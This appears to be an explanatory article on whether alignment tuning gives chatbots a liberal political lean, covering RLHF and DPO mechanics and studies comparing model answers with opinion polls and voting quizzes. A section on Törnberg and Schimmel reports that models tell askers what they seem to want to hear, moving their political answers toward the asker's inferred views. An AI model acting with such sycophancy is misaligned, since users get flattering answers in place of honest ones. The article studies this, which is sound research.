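# Does alignment tuning make language models politically liberal? Evidence from opinion polls and studies of ChatGPT

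## The claim, and how a chat model is trained

Large language models are programs that produce text a word or a piece of a word at a time. The best-known ones are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Before releasing a chatbot, its developer trains the underlying model further to make it helpful and safe, a step called alignment tuning or post-training. Since 2022, several researchers have reported that the resulting chatbots answer political questions more like American liberals than like the American public as a whole. Some of them attribute this to the tuning, while other researchers dispute the lean or its cause.

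Researchers typically test a chatbot by asking it questions that pollsters have already asked people. One common question is whether gun laws should be stricter, less strict or kept as they are now. Stanford Public Pulse's *Overall Policy Direction*, a review of 18 national surveys, reports 60% support for stricter laws in October 2025. A year earlier, 89% of Democrats, 56% of independents and 25% of Republicans wanted stricter laws, according to the Gallup figures in FOX 5 DC's *Poll*. A chatbot that picked "stricter" every time would agree with the majority and be much closer to Democrats than to Republicans. It would also be more one-sided than any of these groups, since even Democrats are not unanimous.

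A position on taxes can be widely seen as liberal and still have majority support. *Most Americans continue to favor raising taxes on corporations, higher-income households* (Cerda, 2025) reports that 58% of US adults would raise tax rates on household income above $400,000, including 74% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic and 43% of Republicans and people who lean Republican. When YouGov asked Americans in late 2025 to classify the statement "Taxes should be raised on the wealthy", 66% called it liberal and 10% called it conservative. Two researchers can therefore disagree about whether a chatbot that backs the increase is liberal, because one measures how people classify its answer and the other measures how many people agree with it.

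### Three claims that need different evidence

The most modest claim is that chat models lean left. Testing it requires a finished chatbot, a set of political questions, a stated standard for judging the answers, and some assurance that the result holds when the wording changes. Researchers don't need to know how the developer built the model.

The claim that tuning causes the lean is stronger, and researchers cannot settle it by testing only a finished chatbot. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, writes that a lean might come from the preferences of the people who rate answers, the text the model first learned from, or the tuning process itself. Telling these apart requires measuring the same model before and after tuning. Companies that sell closed chatbots seldom give outsiders the untuned version, and comparing a new chatbot with an older untuned model does not help much, because the two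 may also differ in size and training text. It can also be unclear whether a model is untuned. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, sorted nine commercial models into untuned and tuned, but warned that vendors' descriptions were incomplete and that one or more of the "untuned" models might have had some tuning.

Researchers can get around this by using models with downloadable weights. Meta released Llama 3.1 in both forms, and Tam compares the two. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) do the tuning themselves and save copies of the model along the way. They ask each copy questions such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" and classify the stance of each reply as support, neutral or oppose.

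The third claim, that the *safety goals* of tuning cause the lean, needs still stronger evidence, from tuning runs that differ only in their safety material. Much of tuning has little to do with safety. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to be helpful, honest and harmless. When these aims conflicted, the people labeling the training data put helpfulness to the user first, and they prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. Bhatia and colleagues similarly point out that the makers of two popular sets of tuning data, WildChat (real conversations with a chatbot) and Alpaca (machine-written tasks), mainly wanted models to follow instructions better, not to hold particular ethical values. If a model moved left after training on Alpaca,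 the shift would be due to tuning, but probably not to safety goals.

### From base model to chatbot

A chat model starts as a *base model*, which its developer trains only to predict the next word in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. Each training step adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. This training does not specifically reward answering questions. Given the line "Should gun laws be stricter?", a base model may continue with a reply, another survey question, or an angry comment thread, because all of these follow such lines on the web. Researchers who want an answer have to add a cue to the prompt. Bhatia and colleagues, for example, add the word "Response:" after the question.

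*Supervised fine-tuning*, or SFT, comes next. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Training still raises the probability of each next word, but the text is now a small collection of examples, about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT. If the sample answers tend to take a side, or to avoid taking one, the model can learn that habit along with the format.

The next step is to collect preference ratings. The SFT model writes several answers to a prompt and a labeler ranks them, because people usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one. OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one.

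Suppose a prompt asks whether the government should tighten gun laws. One draft reads, "Yes. Background checks on every sale would keep guns away from dangerous people." The other reads, "No. New rules burden lawful owners, and criminals ignore them." A labeler marks the "yes" draft as better. The labeler may agree with it, or may just find it more careful or closer to the written guidelines. The data includes only the choice, not the reason for it. If both drafts had argued for tighter laws, the choice would have carried no information about which side to take.

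The developer uses these verdicts to train a *reward model*, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices like this:

P(raters prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and only the gap between them matters. A gap of zero means that labelers are equally likely to pick either answer, and a gap of 1 means that they would pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Training sets the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as likely as possible. Suppose 60% of labelers preferred the "yes" draft on guns. The reward model should then score it about 0.41 higher than the "no" draft, because exp(0.41) is roughly 1.5, the ratio of 60 to 40.

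In the last stage of the InstructGPT recipe, the chat model answers further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called *proximal policy optimization* (PPO) adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts in this stage, with no human labels, so the reward model applied what it had learned from the labelers' choices to text they never saw. The ratings, the reward model and this final optimization together make up *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

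PPO does not simply chase the score. It maximizes

average score − β × (distance from the SFT model)

where the distance, called the KL divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for text similar to what it was trained on, and without a brake the chat model might collapse into a few high-scoring answers and lose its variety.

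They also set out the exact solution to this trade-off, which shows how a rater's choice could pass into the model:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

If the SFT model wrote the two gun answers equally often, then with β at 1 the 60–40 split among raters becomes a 60–40 split in the model's answers. With β at 0.1, the ratio of 1.5 is raised to the tenth power, which is about 58, and the model gives the "yes" answer 98% of the time. An answer that the SFT model almost never wrote stays rare unless its score is much higher. These figures describe the mathematical optimum, which real training only approaches, and real reward models also respond to tone, length and accuracy. The example shows how raters' political preferences could affect a model's answers, but not how large the effect is or in which direction it goes.

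The roughly 40 contractors OpenAI hired for InstructGPT agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues write that the training procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly these labelers and the researchers, and not to "human values" in general. Political prompts were probably a small part of the work. Ouyang and colleagues say only that the prompts could "occasionally include controversial and sensitive topics", and the largest category by far was text generation.

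*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turn the solution above around. If the best tuned model follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the tuned model:

score = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference depends only on the probabilities that the chat model and its starting model assign to the two answers, so the developer can train directly on the pairs. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a larger change when the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order. In the gun example, the labeler's click now changes the chat model directly. A later variant called SimPO also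 drops the comparison with the starting model. The term *preference optimization* covers all of these methods, including PPO.

Developers combine the stages in different ways. According to Tam, Meta tuned Llama 3.1 with several rounds of SFT, DPO and rejection sampling (generating many answers and keeping the best), without reinforcement learning. Newer pipelines often add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the human rating with a check, such as whether code passes a unit test or a final answer matches the reference. No such check exists for whether gun laws should be stricter, so this stage cannot directly reward a political position, though it could still shift one as a side effect.

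### What counts as liberal

In American usage, "liberal" means left of center, and the simplest way to describe people's politics is to place them on a line from very liberal to very conservative. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026) puts 28% of US adults on the liberal side in 2025, 35% on the conservative side and 33% in the middle. Many people do not fit well on this line. Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red vs. Blue*, sorted Americans into nine groups by their answers to 30 questions and found most of them neither consistently liberal nor consistently conservative. The largest group, 18% of the public, is liberal on economics but worries more about crime and supports immigration restrictions more than other mostly Democratic groups do.

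A party or person can be left-wing on economic questions, such as taxes and regulation, but right-wing on social ones, such as abortion and policing, so each kind of question gets its own axis. The Political Compass, an online quiz that researchers have often given to chatbots, added its social axis for this reason. Its makers cite France's National Front, which people call far right although its economic policies have sometimes been to the left of the French Socialists'.

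Echelon Insights' *2025 Political Tribes Briefing* (2025) similarly sorted likely US voters by their answers to nine economic and nine cultural questions. Liberals on both axes made up 43% and conservatives on both 31%. Another 22%, whom the firm calls populists, combined liberal economics with conservative cultural views, and 5% did the reverse. A chatbot that gave the more popular answer to every question would take the liberal side on eight of the nine economic questions and the conservative side on five of the nine cultural ones, with guns a tie. It would be a populist if every question counted equally. A chatbot that gave only liberal answers would match the largest bloc of voters but disagree with the majority on most cultural issues.

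Americans describe themselves as more conservative on economic issues than their answers to policy questions suggest. The Washington Times (2024) reported a Gallup poll in which 39% of Americans called themselves conservative on economic issues and only 23% liberal. But 64% of voters are economically liberal by their answers to Echelon's questions. The samples and dates differ, though hardly enough to explain a gap of that size. A study that compares a chatbot with self-described liberals therefore uses a different standard from one that scores the chatbot's positions issue by issue.

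The wording of a question can also affect the measurement. Voters surveyed by Echelon split 48–48 on whether controlling gun ownership or protecting the right to own guns matters more. Stanford Public Pulse finds steady majorities for "stricter" gun laws, but in one survey 55% opposed limiting the total number of guns. People also disagree about which ideas are liberal or conservative. YouGov found that 73% of conservatives consider a balanced federal budget a conservative idea, while 19% of liberals agree and 32% of liberals call it a liberal one.

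A model leans left only relative to some population, meaning that its answers are closer to the left of that population than to its middle or right. Most of the research uses an American population, but Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) compares AI-written texts on 107 issues with the positions of Sweden's parliamentary parties. Support for government-guaranteed health coverage is a partisan position in the United States, where voters polled by Echelon backed it 62 to 34, but hardly one in Sweden. Santurkar and colleagues, whose OpinionQA data set compares models with US poll respondents, treat a model's agreement with people as dependent on which people are chosen. They note that no model could match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

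## Comparing model answers with opinion polls

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA to find out which Americans a language model's answers resemble. The data set has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys that the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, ran between 2017 and 2021. Thousands of people answered each survey, and Pew recorded their party, income, religion and other traits, so researchers can calculate how each of 60 demographic groups answered.

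Many of the questions have little to do with party politics. One asks how often people worry about their debts, and another asks whether organic fruit is healthier. There are 73 questions on guns, 41 on climate, 19 on immigration and only 4 on abortion, and many others on news, privacy, gender, family and work. Democrats and Republicans give similar answers to many of the questions, so even a clear political lean in a model changes a score averaged over the whole set only slightly.

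### How the score works

Santurkar and colleagues give the model a question, a list of lettered answers and the word "Answer:". They read off the probability that the model writes A, B, C and so on next, ignore all other continuations, and rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to 1. The result is the model's *opinion distribution* for that question.

One Pew question asks how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence, with four answers from "a great deal" to "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues use it to illustrate their method with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, prompted to answer as a Democrat. The model's log probabilities were −0.6 for the first answer, −0.8 for the second and below −13 for the other two. Raising *e* to those powers gives a distribution of about (0.55, 0.45, 0, 0). Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 matters more for some models than for others.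 On average, the models put at least 30% of their probability on the answer letters, and the tuned models put much more there. Some base models may therefore have put much of their probability on text that did not answer the question.

Pew also lets people refuse to answer a question. A refusal doesn't fit on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all", so the researchers leave refusals out and compare refusal rates separately. For people, the opinion distribution is the share of a group that chose each of the remaining answers, adjusted with Pew's weights to correct for over- or underrepresented groups in the sample.

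The last step is to compare the two distributions:

opinion match = average over all questions of [1 − WD / (N − 1)]

N is the number of answers, not counting refusal. WD is the *Wasserstein distance*, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving all of the probability by one answer counts as 1. The distance is largest, at N − 1, when all of the probability has to move from one end of the scale to the other, so the match always lies between 0 and 1. Santurkar and colleagues call this score "alignment", but it is unrelated to alignment tuning.

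The researchers chose this distance because most survey answers have an order, which many common measures ignore. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal", while one model always picks "a fair amount" and another always picks "not at all". The two models score equally badly on total variation, which measures how much probability is on the wrong answers. The Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second, which gives matches of 0.67 and 0. When the last answer is something like "neither" or "about the same", they place it in the middle of the scale.

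Here is an invented example with the four answers to the gun question. The public is an even mix of liberals and conservatives.

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Conservatives | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Public | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Tuned model | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

With ordered answers, the distance is the sum of the gaps between running totals. The model's running totals over the first three answers are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and the liberals' are 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The gaps are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so the distance is 0.3. Dividing by 3 and subtracting from 1 gives a match of 0.90. For conservatives, the gaps are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 1.8 and the match is 0.40. For the public, the distance is 1.05 and the match is 0.65.

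Liberals and conservatives each score 0.75 for similarity to the public. The model is less similar to the public than either group, partly because its answers lean to one side and partly because they vary less than those of any group of people.

### What the 2023 comparison found

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer. All of them date from the GPT-3 generation and are now of historical interest. The researchers classed OpenAI's ada and davinci and AI21's J1-Grande and J1-Jumbo as base models. The other five were tuned, including OpenAI's text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, which had supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF as well.

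The base models best matched people who were moderate to conservative, had low incomes, and were Protestant or Roman Catholic. OpenAI's tuned models as a group were closer to people who were liberal, well educated, well off and often not religious. These are some of the scores:

| Opinion match with | davinci (base) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | J1-Grande (base) | J1-Grande v2 beta (tuned) |
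|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.781 | 0.714 | 0.762 | 0.718 | 0.792 | 0.795 |
| Republicans | 0.769 | 0.703 | 0.742 | 0.679 | 0.797 | 0.776 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.710 | 0.764 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |
| Protestants | 0.787 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.694 | 0.811 | 0.797 |
| Roman Catholics | 0.792 | 0.714 | 0.759 | 0.701 | 0.812 | 0.806 |
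| Agnostics | 0.767 | 0.714 | 0.770 | 0.716 | 0.782 | 0.781 |

The base model davinci matched the poorest income group better than the richest, and Catholics better than agnostics, while text-davinci-003 reversed both orders. The match with Democrats was 0.039 higher than the match with Republicans for text-davinci-003, compared with 0.012 higher for davinci.

But text-davinci-003 also matched Democrats less well than davinci did, at 0.718 against 0.781. Its match with every group in the table was lower, and the drop was larger for Republicans than for Democrats. The tuned model therefore "moved toward liberals" only in a relative sense. It also matched the American public as a whole less well than davinci did. Santurkar and colleagues found that all 60 demographic groups were closer to the public than any of the nine models was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and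 Republicans match each other on climate change.

The tuned models differed from one another. AI21 tuned J1-Grande v2 beta to follow instructions, but its answers still matched low earners better than high earners and Catholics better than agnostics. Santurkar and colleagues describe it as similar to the base models, though its party scores fit that description less well. J1-Grande was slightly closer to Republicans, by 0.005, and the tuned version was closer to Democrats by 0.019, a change nearly as large as the one between davinci and text-davinci-003. The party gap for text-davinci-001 was almost the same as for davinci, and a small tuned model, text-ada-001, was closer to Republicans (0.705) than to Democrats (0.696).

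These comparisons are loose because the vendors have not fully described their models. For instance, OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, not on davinci, which could explain some of the difference between text-davinci-002 and davinci.

The lean also varied by topic. Santurkar and colleagues sorted the questions into 23 topics and found the group that best matched each model on every topic. Both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 best matched conservatives on some topics, including religion, although that topic has only 12 questions. On average across traits such as income, religion and ideology, the group that best matched text-davinci-003 overall was also its best match on 57.5% of topics. For the other models, the figure was between 39% and 62%. The researchers call the result "a patchwork of disparate opinions" and add that people can be inconsistent too.

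### Answering as someone else

If a model can give conservative answers but doesn't by default, a prompt might correct the lean. Santurkar and colleagues tried this on 500 questions on which groups often disagree. They described each of 22 groups to the model in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description, and as an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. For each question they kept whichever version worked best, which favors the models.

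Most models came somewhat closer to the group in the prompt, but the differences between groups remained. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.773 for matching liberals when prompted as a liberal and 0.748 for matching conservatives when prompted as a conservative. The base model davinci scored higher on both, at 0.828 and 0.845. In a policy brief on the work, Santurkar and colleagues explain that a prompt can bring a liberal-leaning model closer to both liberals and conservatives, but the model will still represent liberals better.

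### Near certainty in one answer

Much of the mismatch between text-davinci-003 and the polls comes from the model typically putting more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. For example, its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Real groups of people are more divided, even on issues where their party has a clear position.

A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer can match a group poorly even when most of the group chooses that answer. Suppose Democrats split 60–40 on a yes-or-no question. A model that gives the majority answer 100% probability has a match score of only 0.60 with them, while one that gives each answer 50% scores 0.90 without favoring either side. Some critics therefore suspect that base models score well because their answers are noisy.

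To separate certainty from political lean, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened the human distributions until nearly all of a group's weight was on its most popular answer, then compared the models with these exaggerated groups on contentious topics. The answers of text-davinci-003 converged on the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. Similarly, in the invented gun example, the tuned model scores 0.90 against the actual liberals but would score 0.97 against liberals who all answered "a great deal." The researchers conclude that tuning with human feedback had pushed the model toward "caricatures" of liberals. Comparing only the most popular answers would make the model seem highly representative of Democrats and hide the disagreement among them.

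How much this matters depends on what the model is for. A social scientist who wants to simulate a poll needs the spread of opinion, and text-davinci-003 would have been a poor tool for that. But an ordinary Democrat who answered all 1,498 questions would also score well below 1 against the distribution of Democrats, because one person, like the model, gives one answer to each question. A low match is therefore weak evidence of unusual views, and the order of the groups is better evidence of a model's lean than the level of the scores. Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe and warn developers against simply maximizing the match, since a model that matched the public perfectly would also reproduce its prejudices.

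OpenAI's three larger tuned models nearly always took a position, at least in this format. They put only 2% to 4% of their probability on "Refused", close to the 1.5% for Pew's respondents, even though developers encourage tuned models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues. The base models put 13% to 21% there, but that need not reflect reluctance to answer, because a model that spread its probability evenly over five letters would put 20% on the refusal option.

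### Do the scores reveal who rated the answers?

OpenAI published some demographics of the labelers who rated answers for InstructGPT. They were mostly young, many were Southeast Asian or white, and most had a college degree. Almost none were 65 or older. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups OpenAI's tuned models matched best were demographically similar to these labelers, and that people over 65 were among the groups that all the models matched poorly.

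In a footnote, Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the tuned models had absorbed their raters' opinions. OpenAI has not disclosed the data or the workers behind its commercial models, so nobody outside the company can check whether the InstructGPT labelers resemble the people who rated answers for text-davinci-003. The version they published at a machine learning conference in 2023 keeps the comparison with the labelers but drops the footnote.

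The base model davinci, which no labeler had rated, already matched people aged 18 to 29 better than people over 65, with scores of 0.795 and 0.770. If the shortage of older labelers had affected the model, this gap should have grown with tuning. Instead, it almost disappeared in text-davinci-003, which scored 0.700 for the younger group and 0.698 for the older. Raters may still influence a model's politics, but the age scores are another reason not to infer this from a demographic resemblance between raters and the groups a model matches.

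### Comparing models with other countries

OpinionQA covers only the United States. Esin Durmus, who had worked on it, then led a similar project at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a data set of 2,556 questions. Of these, 2,203 come from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic study of beliefs around the world.

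They tested one tuned model, which Anthropic had trained with human ratings and with Constitutional AI, a method in which a written list of principles guides the tuning. Most of its training text was in English, and most of its raters were North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. But some of the principles encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States.

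For each question, Durmus and colleagues compared the model's probabilities with the average answers in each country. Their similarity score, 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, depends on how much the two distributions overlap. It does not depend on the order of the answers, and a model one step away from everyone else therefore gets the same score as one at the opposite end of the scale.

The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries, but on some questions they were far more one-sided than the answers of any country. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

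Asking how someone from a particular country would respond changed the model's answers, but did not always make them more accurate. About 31% of both Americans and Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model assigned that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how someone from Russia would respond, more than twice the share of Russians who hold this view. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the answers closer to those of speakers of those languages.

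Durmus and colleagues also varied how much RLHF the model received and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions its answers resembled. This is some evidence against a large effect of RLHF, but the comparison was between countries. A model could move from the center of American opinion to its left and still be closer to Americans than to Russians, and a score based on national averages might barely change.

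### Later models

More recent poll comparisons include models such as GPT-5, but they test only tuned models and so cannot isolate the effect of tuning.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used the OpinionQA formula to compare models with people in 66 countries and regions on 144 questions from the World Values Survey. They showed each model five examples and had it write out a percentage for every answer, which had worked better in earlier tests than reading next-token probabilities. GPT-5 had the highest average match of the eight models, at 0.862, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo was among the lowest. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 for the United States, 0.786 for Egypt and, with English prompts, only 0.817 for China, so a model's opinions do not simply follow the nationality of its developer.

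As a check, Liu and colleagues also computed how well the average of all the human answers matches each country. DeepSeek-R1's match with Chile, 0.895, is one of its highest, but that average matches Chile even better. The model did about as well as the average for the United States, better for some other rich countries and worse for most of the world.

Prompts worked better here than in the 2023 studies. GPT-5's match with China rose from 0.835 to 0.895 when the researchers told it to answer as a Chinese person, and to 0.860 when they only asked in Chinese. Newer models may be better at this, but the method probably helps too, because a model that has to write "31%, 4%, 30%, 35%" is in effect describing how a population would answer. It could do that well and still give the same one-sided answer every time a user asks for its view, so these scores don't show that newer models have lost the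 near certainty of text-davinci-003.

For *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models 1,540 questions from the same 15 Pew surveys in April 2026. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered with a single letter, and the researchers used the Wasserstein distance to measure whether that answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers.

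All six models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57% to 63% of the questions. On the 293 questions that divide the parties most, the range was 75% to 82%. Much newer models from five developers thus share the lean that Santurkar and colleagues saw in text-davinci-003, at least when judged by the same polls. These percentages do not measure how far a model is from each party. If 90% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans say yes to a question, a model that says yes counts as closer to Democrats, even though most Republicans agree with it.

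Törnberg and Schimmel asked the newer models 500 of the most partisan questions three more times, with a setting that allows the answers to vary. In most cases a model chose the same letter every time, so by this measure near certainty in one answer is still common.

Their main experiment changed only who was asking. On the 500 partisan questions, the six models were closer to Democrats 70% to 77% of the time by default. When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to between 14% and 43%, and all six were closer to Republicans on most questions. When the asker was introduced as a progressive Democrat, the share rose to between 85% and 93%. By average change in distance, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left.

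Törnberg and Schimmel see this as *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They think even a bare survey question suggests a certain kind of asker. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the replies named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. When they asked which answer this person wanted, 75% of the time the models picked the one that Democrats favor. When the asker was explicitly progressive, that share rose only to 87%.

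The models may instead have treated the opening as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably plays some part, but argue that it cannot fully explain the shift, because the models that leaned furthest left by default also moved the most to the right, whereas a model with firm views should have moved less. This argument is not very strong, because there are only six models, and if all of them followed the instruction and ended up in about the same place, those that started furthest left would also have moved the most. The replies about what the asker wants are better evidence, though a model's account of its own reasons can be wrong.

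In either case, the default lean is not just a response to being questioned by academics. Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the 30 most partisan questions with the asker described as an ordinary American, a student or a retiree. The student description made practically no difference. The other two moved the answers slightly to the right, by 0.035 and 0.032 on the distance scale, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican.

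## Political questionnaires given to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and researchers soon began giving it the political quizzes that people take online. These quizzes have far fewer questions than OpinionQA and combine the answers into a single result, such as the best-matching party or a point on a chart. The result is easy to report, but it depends on how the quiz makers score the answers.

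### Voting quizzes from Germany and the Netherlands

In *The political ideology of conversational AI*, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023) tested ChatGPT within weeks of its release. They used the Political Compass and two voting advice applications, public quizzes that compare a user's answers with the positions of political parties. They preregistered all three experiments, filing their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick the most striking analysis afterwards. Their 630 prompts contain 130 different statements, most of which they gave to ChatGPT six times.

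The main quiz was Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which people used more than 21 million times during the 2021 federal election. It has 38 statements, and the parties supply their own positions on each. ChatGPT had to answer "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". It earned a full point for giving the same answer as a party, half a point for being one step away, and nothing for the opposite answer. Its match with a party is the points it earned as a percentage of the 38 possible.

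| Match with ChatGPT (%) | Socialists | Social Democrats | Greens | Liberals | Conservatives | Nationalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 67.1 | 64.5 | 72.4 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| Same prompts again | 63.2 | 57.9 | 65.8 | 51.3 | 56.6 | 44.7 |
| Statements in reverse order | 71.1 | 60.5 | 71.1 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 36.8 |
| "Please" and "thank you" added | 73.7 | 65.8 | 78.9 | 51.3 | 48.7 | 31.6 |
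| Statements negated | 75.0 | 64.5 | 75.0 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 38.2 |
| Statements in Spanish | 71.1 | 65.8 | 71.1 | 51.3 | 56.6 | 39.5 |

Someone who answered "neutral" to every statement would score about 53% with both the Greens and the Nationalists, and 62% with the Conservatives, who were neutral on nine statements. ChatGPT's 55.3% with the Conservatives is therefore a fairly poor match, and its 38.2% with the Nationalists means it disagreed with them more often than not.

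ChatGPT's answers supported higher taxes on air travel, tighter limits on rent increases and a 12-euro minimum wage. But they differed from the Greens' positions on several issues. They opposed a general speed limit on highways, supported abolishing a tax surcharge that the Greens wanted to keep, and supported granting asylum only to people facing political persecution.

The last five rows of the table are robustness checks. The negated version matters most because ChatGPT had agreed with 20 of the 38 statements and disagreed with only 5, so it might simply have tended to say yes. In that case, adding "not" to every statement should have reversed the political lean of its answers, but they still matched the Greens at 75%. The plain repeat, which used identical prompts in the same order, shows how much the answers vary by chance. The match with the Greens fell by 6.6 points, about as large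 a shift as any of the deliberate changes produced.

The Greens were 21 to 47 points ahead of the Nationalists in every run, so ChatGPT's lean to the left is well supported for this quiz. Its match with the Greens in particular is less certain, because the Socialists tied with them in three of the six rows and were never more than about five points behind.

Hartmann and colleagues also compared ChatGPT with German voters. They divided each party's match by the sum of all six and treated the result as ChatGPT's probability of voting for that party. By this measure, ChatGPT favored the Socialists 13.7 percentage points more than the electorate did. Most of that gap comes from the method. Because the six matches are fairly close, each party gets about a sixth of the vote, and a party that won only about 5% looks heavily favored. A person who answered "neutral" to everything would also appear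 to favor the Socialists by more than 10 points.

The Dutch quiz, StemWijzer, gave a similar but weaker result. ChatGPT matched the green party GroenLinks on 47% of 30 statements and the Socialist Party and the Labour Party on 40% each, so GroenLinks led by about two statements. On the Political Compass, ChatGPT scored in the *libertarian left*, which means left-wing on economics and in favor of personal freedom on social questions. It stayed there through the same five checks.

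Hartmann and colleagues suggested three possible causes of the lean but tested none of them. The web text that ChatGPT learned from may contain human biases. The people who wrote sample answers and ranked drafts may have passed on their preferences. OpenAI's content filters, which are supposed to prevent harmful text, may also have influenced the answers. Only the last would support the claim that safety goals cause the lean.

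### ChatGPT compared with its own Democrats and Republicans

In *More human than human*, published in *Public Choice*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) compared ChatGPT's default answers with the answers it gives when posing as a partisan. They sent the model all 62 Political Compass statements in one prompt and asked for a row for each, listing the statement, the model's own choice, an average Democrat's choice, and an average Republican's choice. The choices ran from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 3 for "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

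Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, so the researchers ran the questionnaire 100 times, with the statements in a new random order each time. They then used the *bootstrap*, a standard way to estimate how much an average depends on chance. For each statement, they drew 1,000 random samples of 100 answers from the 100 they had, allowing repeats, and averaged each sample. This method accounts for random variation but not for an error that recurs in every run.

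Finally, they fitted a straight line through the averages for the 62 statements:

default answer = β₀ + β₁ × partisan's answer + error

When both sets of answers are put on a common scale, β₁ is their correlation. It is 1 if the two sets rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are exact opposites. ChatGPT's default answers had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the average Democrat. Their correlation with those of the average Republican was −0.12, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In versions for other countries, the default answers correlated at 0.97 with those of a supporter of Brazil's Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and at 0.98 with those of a supporter of Britain's Labour Party. The correlations with supporters of Jair Bolsonaro and the British Conservatives were clearly negative.

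The researchers added several checks. In one, they asked ChatGPT to answer as a "radical" Democrat and as a "radical" Republican, and its default answers had correlations of 0.94 with the first and −0.86 with the second. They also ran a placebo test using nonpolitical questions that ChatGPT wrote, such as whether people prefer to watch movies at home or in theaters. On these, the default answers correlated strongly with those of both partisans, as expected if the difference on the Compass is political.

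In another check, the model answered as members of various professions. Its answers as a soldier were closer to its answers as a Democrat than to those as a Republican, although American veterans and service members lean Republican. Motoki and colleagues see this as further evidence of a Democratic bias. It could also mean that the model imitates Republicans poorly, which would undermine the main comparison.

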